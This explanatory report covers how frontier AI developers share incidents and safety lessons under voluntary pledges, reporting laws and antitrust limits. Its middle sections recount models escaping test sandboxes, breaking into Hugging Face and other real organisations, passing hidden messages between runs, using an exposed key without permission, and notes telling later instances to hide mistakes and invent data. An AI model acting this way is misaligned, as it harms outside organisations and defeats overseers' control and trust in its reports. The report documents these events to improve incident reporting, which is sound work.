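# How frontier AI developers share incidents and safety lessons with one another

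## What developers have promised, and are required, to share

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They are commercial rivals, but they build and test similar models in similar ways, so a fault found at one company may well exist at the others. Since 2023 they have promised governments more than once to work toward sharing safety information. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious failures. Those reports go to public authorities, and a developer can meet all these requirements without telling its competitors anything.

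### Why one company's failure concerns its rivals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation with insufficient safeguards, and the models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). If one of those firms had caught its own incident and told the others about it, they would have had reason to check their test environments before the summer.

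A company that admits a failure risks bad press, lawsuits and the attention of regulators, and it may have to reveal how it trains or guards its models. Its competitors can fix the same fault without having suffered it, and they don't have to give anything in return. In the short run, each company therefore does best by learning from others' failures without disclosing its own, but if all of them do this, none can learn from the others.

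Developers also have reasons to share. A disaster at one company would damage trust in the whole industry, and a company that shares information may later receive something useful in return. But this exchange depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit founded in 2023 through which large AI developers share safety information, acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. Uncertainty about what antitrust and other laws permit makes them even more cautious.

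### Incidents, near misses and what people do about them

An incident is an event in which an AI model or its safeguards failed and caused harm or crossed a limit set by its operator. A near miss could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. If the agent gets out and reaches the internet against the operator's rules, that is an incident, even if it harms nobody. If an engineer notices the gap in the sandbox before the agent uses it, that is a near miss.

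*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws the line elsewhere, using real-world harm as the test and treating near misses as one kind of incident. By that usage, the harmless escape would be a near miss. The paper also notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, so anyone reading a promise or a statute about "incidents" has to check which events it covers.

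Near misses expose a weakness before it causes harm, but outsiders rarely have an easy way to learn about them. At the time of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), the AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. A rival's engineers would not have found near misses or unexploited weaknesses there.

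In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separated three activities that people often run together:

- **Information sharing** is continuing and usually voluntary. Knowledge moves in several directions, between developers, researchers and governments, and the purpose is to learn collectively and prevent failures.
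- **Incident reporting** follows a particular event. A developer notifies an authority within a set period, normally because the law requires it, so that the authority can oversee safety.
- **Incident response** happens in real time, once somebody has identified an incident. Its purpose is to contain the damage and repair the cause. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead it, with outside help where they need it.

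A company can be good at responding to incidents but poor at reporting them. As an example of its capacity to respond, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, that it had rolled back an update to GPT-4o after finding the model overly flattering. Yet the institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

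Whether developers should have to report near misses is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would overwhelm authorities with weak signals, and that companies will limit what they tell each other if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the point about companies' incentives to share is sound.

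*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, instead recommends making reports of near misses mandatory and piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from legal action if it meets stated conditions. Kara points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. This is good evidence that the present duties miss important events, but it does not settle whether a wider duty would make companies more or less candid, which is why the safe harbour is essential to the proposal.

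### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies committed "to sharing information across the industry" and with governments, civil society and academia.

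The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is more cautious. In the second of eight commitments, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. Their only firm duty was to establish or join a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared safety standards and best practices, which "can facilitate" sharing information on advances in frontier capabilities and on emerging risks and threats. A company could therefore meet the letter of the commitment by joining a forum, even if it disclosed nothing to the other members.

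Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which meant systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The sharing commitment mentions no particular models, so this limit has little effect on it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The better reading is that the newer reporting laws have not met that condition, at least for sharing between companies, because they do not deal with such sharing, though a company could argue otherwise.

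The sharing commitment does not mention incidents or near misses. Its closest term is "attempts to circumvent safeguards," but that phrase describes what users do to a model, and it is a poor fit for a model that leaves its sandbox unprompted.

Nor did anybody set up a way to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to fill the gap. They scored 16 companies: the first seven, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Four indicators concern sharing:

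| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Established or joined a forum or mechanism | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| The forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

The perfect score in the top row means little because every company earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that members exchanged information on risks there. Companies earned credit for sharing information on risks largely through membership of the FMF. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models, met the government indicator.

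These figures measure public disclosure, and the companies had never promised to publish what they tell each other, so a company with a low score may still share a good deal privately. Belonging to a forum is also weak evidence that a company reports its own failures there. An earlier check likewise depended on what companies disclosed. In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies contained less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as watermarking.

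### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Ten months later, a wider group of companies took up the pledge, but the new version contained less about information sharing. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included all seven companies in the first White House group, as well as companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government added signatories to the official text on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to 20.

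The signatories' only promise about sharing among companies was "to work toward information sharing". The phrase appears in a list of current best practices that largely repeats the White House headings. The list omits the forum and does not specify what the companies should share or with whom. The text covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It has no end date, though signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

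The commitments cover transparency towards governments and the public in much more detail. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they implement it. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. A competitor could in principle be a trusted actor, but companies are not obliged to treat one that way.

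This text does not mention incidents or near misses either, and no outside body checks compliance. Companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own frameworks. Only the promise to publish a framework is easy to verify. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all twelve are among the 20 signatories.

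In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, systematically shared incident data or model failures with industry partners. For Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it cited an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum had announced in 2025, but it was unclear how the agreement was being used.

### What the law requires

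Legal duties are far more exact about timing and recipients.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| **Reportable event** | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
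| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In both US states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's SB 53 (2025) sets a high threshold for reporting. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must report an event that caused no harm only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and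 in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model's intrusion into another firm's servers can easily fall below the threshold if nobody is hurt, as Californian officials concluded about the Hugging Face breach. The duty to report also applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same list of events. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Matias and Zhang nonetheless warn that the act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

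Both states keep the reports away from competitors. California exempts them from its public records law, and officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar exemption and lets the office forward reports to other government bodies. Each state will produce an annual summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, and trade secrets will be left out. A count of incidents by type would not help an engineer at another company find the same fault. New York's office may consider further requirements, including "sharing plans and protocols".

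The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would override the incident-reporting provisions in California, New York and Illinois if passed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

In the EU, the AI Act places the duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other appropriate means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed the code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

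Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental-rights law. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguard that failed or was circumvented.

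This is the analysis a rival's safety team would most want to read, but the developer is only required to share it with the authorities. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

The code has only limited requirements on near misses. A developer must include data on them in its incident report if they form a pattern connected to the incident. It must also revise its risk assessment when a serious incident or near miss involving its own model "or a similar model" materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The code's definition of a similar model is broad enough to include a competitor's. But the code does not require competitors to share their near misses with one another, so a developer may not know about one that should lead it to revise its assessment.

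## Which channels carry lessons between developers

Legally required reports go to public authorities, so developers have to learn of rivals' failures in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private exchange for this purpose. Companies also publish accounts of their own incidents, test each other's models and hear from shared suppliers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the warnings traceable by outsiders came through a public announcement and a shared supplier.

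### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The FMF had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. As a simpler step in the meantime, it alerted researchers in similar jobs at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports.

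In May 2026, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and all the Chinese developers were not members. The FMF has said it wants to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

Information must fall into one of three categories before a member can share it under the agreement:

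- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. A jailbreak is an example.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a frontier model or gain unauthorised access to it. A member might share a cyber-threat indicator, which is a technical trace of an attacker's activity.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody to develop a biological weapon.

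The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and planning for incidents. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks, for example, may use it to test its own model or to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to improve its product in other ways.

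Legal and technical arrangements are supposed to keep the exchange confidential and within antitrust law, and to protect intellectual property. The Frontier Model Forum has not explained how these arrangements work, including who at each company may see a report and whether recipients know who sent it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the first year of information-sharing among its members. It reports that members shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and used them to make their own models and systems safer. The FMF also reports using what they shared to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions in biology or cybersecurity that have both legitimate and harmful purposes.

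The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is encouraging, but outsiders can't check how it works in practice. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. None includes the text of the agreement, the number of items shared or a named case, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the items. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a working jailbreak. But publishing the number of reports each year, or the usual delay between discovering a flaw and sharing it, would not help them.

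The categories suit attacks on models better than misbehaviour by models. The FMF defines a threat as something that targets a frontier model, so a model that attacks somebody else doesn't count. Capabilities of concern include autonomy and offensive hacking, so a member could report that its model is able to escape from a sandbox, but this category covers the ability rather than an actual escape. The first category is the closest fit, because a tendency to ignore the operator's limits is a weakness that compromises safety. Yet the FMF's examples there are all ways of attacking a model or bypassing its safeguards. A company could probably share an incident of this kind under the agreement, but it could also argue that the agreement doesn't cover it.

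The FMF argues that voluntary channels are the best place for near misses, but its categories do not mention them. A near miss that exposed a flaw in a model would qualify, but one caused by a badly configured test network might not, because the flaw would be in the network.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in separate test runs had found a way to leave one another messages and pooled their discoveries.

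OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and they took it offline. But the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's own teams had not shared the lesson with one another, let alone with other developers.

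The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. On 20 July the two companies compared the credentials each had found in its investigation, and they matched. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents breaking the rules. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

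The first notice, from OpenAI (2026), contained only preliminary findings, but a rival could act on its report that models under test had reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed. Anthropic began to review its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives OpenAI's public disclosure as the reason for the review and does not mention a private warning from the FMF or anyone else.

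Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The organisations had not noticed. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, which tests models for several developers, and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, a different cause from OpenAI's.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The OpenAI case is presumably separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own environment. The likely sequence is that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, the review led Anthropic to alert Irregular, and Irregular then alerted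 its other customers. The dates fit this sequence but do not prove that Anthropic's notice prompted Irregular to alert the others.

The public heard about the cases at very different times:

| Developer | Learned of its own case | Told the public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19–20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
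| Meta | Late July | 5 August | A press report |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | An enquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) is the source of the date for Meta. Fortune (2026) credits The Information, a technology news site, with breaking the story. Meta promised more detail after its investigation, and Irregular promised a paper on securing test environments, according to SiliconANGLE.

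Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the last big developers without a disclosed lapse. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and Google decided that this did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Willison (2026) reports Google's reasoning that the model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real. That is a fair argument about harm, but it overlooks what other developers could have learned. Even a harmless intrusion exposes an open connection, and other developers would have wanted to know what made the model stop. Irregular's warning had limited the effect of Google's decision, because the other three developers already knew about the fault, but developers with other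 suppliers had less information.

The early accounts were also incomplete. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a batch its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A rival that relied on the July account might have checked only its network settings.

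Outsiders also found some incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing an unintended connection would not have helped. Willison also cites an outside report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

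Public authorities contributed little to the exchange. California did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour, but only because OpenAI had chosen to work with them.

### Public reports, joint tests and federal guidance

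The channels differ in who hears the lesson, and in how soon and how fully they hear it.

| Channel | Who receives the lesson | How fast | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Six member companies | No published deadline | Can include working material, such as jailbreaks |
| Public incident report | Everyone | Days to months | From a short notice to a full technical report |
| Shared testing supplier | The supplier's customers | Within days in July 2026 | Enough for a customer to identify its own case |
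| Tests of a rival's models | The rival, then the public | After the model's release | Results of particular tests |
| Federal voluntary practices | Three US agencies | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

Public reports reach the most people, and developers have begun to publish them regularly. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour during training and testing, the earliest from October 2025. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another, an unreleased model found an exposed access key online and used it without permission.

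Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that OpenAI also set itself deadlines. It will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a closer look within 12. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other companies, go on a slower track, though OpenAI may issue a preliminary notice. The Hugging Face breach would probably have gone on that track. The deadlines are therefore weakest for incidents that other companies most urgently need to hear about.

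A disclosure deadline also does little if the developer is slow to notice the incident. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found out in late September, and the police heard in early October. In another case, a model meant to complete a practice version of a government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both cases. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for such reports, with criteria for what it publishes and when.

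OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct approach in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and both published the results. A rival's tests can catch a fault that the developer's own tests miss. But tests of released models would not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach, because only OpenAI's staff could use that prototype. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

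The US government became involved in October 2026, when a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and assigned a senior official to design a process. That month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

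By Hoefer's definition, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if this harms nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Misbehaviour that an attacker directs, for instance by planting instructions for the agent to read, does not count as a control incident.

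These definitions fit the summer's events far better than the FMF's categories do. Under them, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May was probably already a control incident, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. It also provides channels for telling the three agencies, which would have to pass the lesson on for rival developers to benefit.

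Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standard can turn one company's lesson into common practice, but it takes much longer to write than a warning. All three already belong to the FMF, so the new body would not by itself bring in the developers that the FMF leaves out.

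### Mandatory reports and voluntary sharing

GovAI published its policy brief on 18 September, the day Google's cases became public. Besides mandatory reports of near misses and a trial of safe harbours, Kara makes five recommendations, and most of them address a problem that came up that summer:

- Reporting duties should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach and the Irregular cases all happened during evaluations.
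- It should be easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until four days after its announcement.
- Rules should specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic could find January's incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.
- Serious incidents and near misses should lead to independent investigations, which currently depend on the developer's consent.
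- Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, and regulators should check that they do it and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Only the last of these would directly oblige anyone to get a lesson to competitors.

The FMF had argued against broad duties in May, two months before the breach. It warned, among other things, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the developer has already finished its analysis. Anthropic's change of mind supports this. But Anthropic published its flawed first account within a week of the discovery and used it to urge other developers to check their own tests. The EU's code of practice addresses the problem with a quick first report and a full analysis later.

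The FMF's larger worry is that broad mandatory reporting discourages voluntary sharing. This is harder to test because the sharing happens in private, but the events of the summer give it little support. Google kept its cases from the public for seven weeks even though California's reporting duty was narrow. Google may have told the other FMF members about them, but outsiders cannot know.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) objects to duties that sharing can trigger, and this objection is easier to address. Lawmakers could tie the duty to the incident, so that a company owes the authorities the same report whether or not it has told its rivals. The FMF would not have to change its role, since it told a NIST workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

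## Sharing within antitrust law and confidentiality

Like reporting duties, antitrust law and confidentiality concerns can discourage companies from sharing. Rivals who exchange information can break antitrust law, which protects competition, and a candid account of a failure can reveal secrets or be used in a lawsuit. US law gives developers much more room to share technical lessons than to agree on when to release their models, but companies, officials and critics often argue about both at once.

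### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that underlies US antitrust policy, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between companies, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not breach it.

Courts treat price fixing, dividing up markets and a few similar agreements as per se violations, condemning them without weighing their effects. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies even from cooperation that courts would allow. A company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, and customers or state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials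 see no problem.

An exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason. The worry is that competitors who know each other's plans can hold back together without ever making an explicit deal. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, list three factors:

- **Strategic or routine:** could a rival use the information to adjust its prices, products or release dates?
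- **Current or historical:** does it describe what a company is doing now, or what it did some time ago?
- **Company-specific or aggregated:** can the recipient tell which company it concerns?

ITIF would presume an exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough and is suitably aggregated. Safety lessons do not easily meet the last two conditions, because a warning is most useful before the flaw is fixed and engineers need the details that aggregation removes. As a starting point, ITIF suggests restoring a safe harbour that federal agencies wrote for healthcare in 1996. For surveys of prices and costs, that safe harbour required data more than three months old. A warning about an open internet connection in a test environment would be of little use by then. The legal case for sharing a safety lesson therefore depends mainly on showing that the lesson is not strategic information.

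Here is how three items might fare:

| Item | Strategic? | Current? | Company-specific? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that defeats several models | No | Yes | Barely | Low |
| An account of an incident that reveals an unreleased model's abilities and schedule | Partly | Yes | Yes | Moderate, but mostly avoidable |
| An agreement to delay a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | High, possibly a per se violation |

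Companies that receive the jailbreak can use it to repair their own models, and each still decides alone what to sell and when.

The sender needs to edit the incident account before sharing it. A rival's engineers need to know how the agent got out, which check failed and how to look for the same fault, but not the launch month or the model's benchmark scores. Sometimes the lesson is an unreleased model's ability, such as finding a new way out of a sandbox. The sender can then describe the ability without the launch schedule and restrict the account to safety staff. The FMF's limits on how members use what they receive also help.

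Editing can't make the agreement to delay lawful, because the companies would still be agreeing to limit what they supply, which courts ordinarily treat as a per se violation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for defecting, are also the best evidence that an unlawful agreement exists. Companies can discuss a flaw that affects all of them, but each should then decide separately whether to postpone its own release.

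Safety alone is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower engineering quality and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which rests on Congress's judgement that competition serves the public. A developer therefore can't expect to win by arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company can't count on that.

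The ruling is much less of a threat to sharing lessons. A developer that tells others about a jailbreak can argue that this improves everyone's products while the companies keep competing, so it doesn't have to argue that competition is harmful.

### Missing guidance and the available routes

In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors that described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal and now chairs the FTC, has said it left millions of businesses "in the dark".

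The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's comments, and accepted submissions until 24 April. By August they had issued nothing on AI security, according to Schnabel and Crane's Just Security article, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In November antitrust specialists were still asking for guidance.

Companies do have other routes, though none suits an urgent warning about a misbehaving model:

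| Route | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan | Often takes months |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason instead of per se treatment, and actual instead of triple damages | Requires notification and excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures | Does not clearly cover misbehaviour by AI models |

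Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify under the research act, whose definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information. Schnabel and Crane reply that AI research moves too fast for formal contracts. The act could suit a standing agreement like the FMF's, but it is little help to an engineer who finds a flaw and wants to call a counterpart at another company right away.

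The 2015 Act grew out of a similar problem. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department found that lawyers' warnings about antitrust were making companies reluctant to share cyber-threat information with competitors. The agencies jointly stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing, but their statement could not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Twenty months later, Congress provided in the Act that sharing such information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law.

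The Act expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension, so a company would need to check that it is in force before relying on it. Its scope is also uncertain. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers some sharing of safety research, while Schnabel and Crane believe it does not reach the current risks from AI. Coverage probably depends largely on what the company shares. Technical traces of an agent's break-in look like ordinary cyber-threat indicators, but an explanation of why the agent ignored its operator's limits does not.

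### What happened with distillation

These doubts have arisen in practice over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information about large-scale distillation of their models by Chinese developers. Each company sees only the activity on its own service, so comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use would help all three. In comments to the agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies had begun to share such information through the FMF but were unsure what the law allowed.

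Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, later said in testimony that Schnabel and Crane quote that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

That division makes legal sense. Identifying distillation mostly means exchanging facts, but countering it could mean rivals jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which resembles a boycott, or jointly limiting access to new models, which resembles limiting output.

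Meserole's account is good evidence that antitrust concerns have narrowed what the companies discuss, although the companies he represents would benefit from looser rules. It is weaker evidence that those concerns have limited the sharing of lessons from incidents. Distillation helps cheaper competitors catch up, so joint action against it protects the companies' market position as well as national security. A warning about a faulty sandbox does not bring the same commercial benefit, and FMF members were already exchanging jailbreaks and vulnerabilities under the same antitrust law.

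### The dispute over a new exemption

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would exempt companies from antitrust liability when they share information or help one another to address any of six risks:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation, if it significantly threatens national security
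- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI
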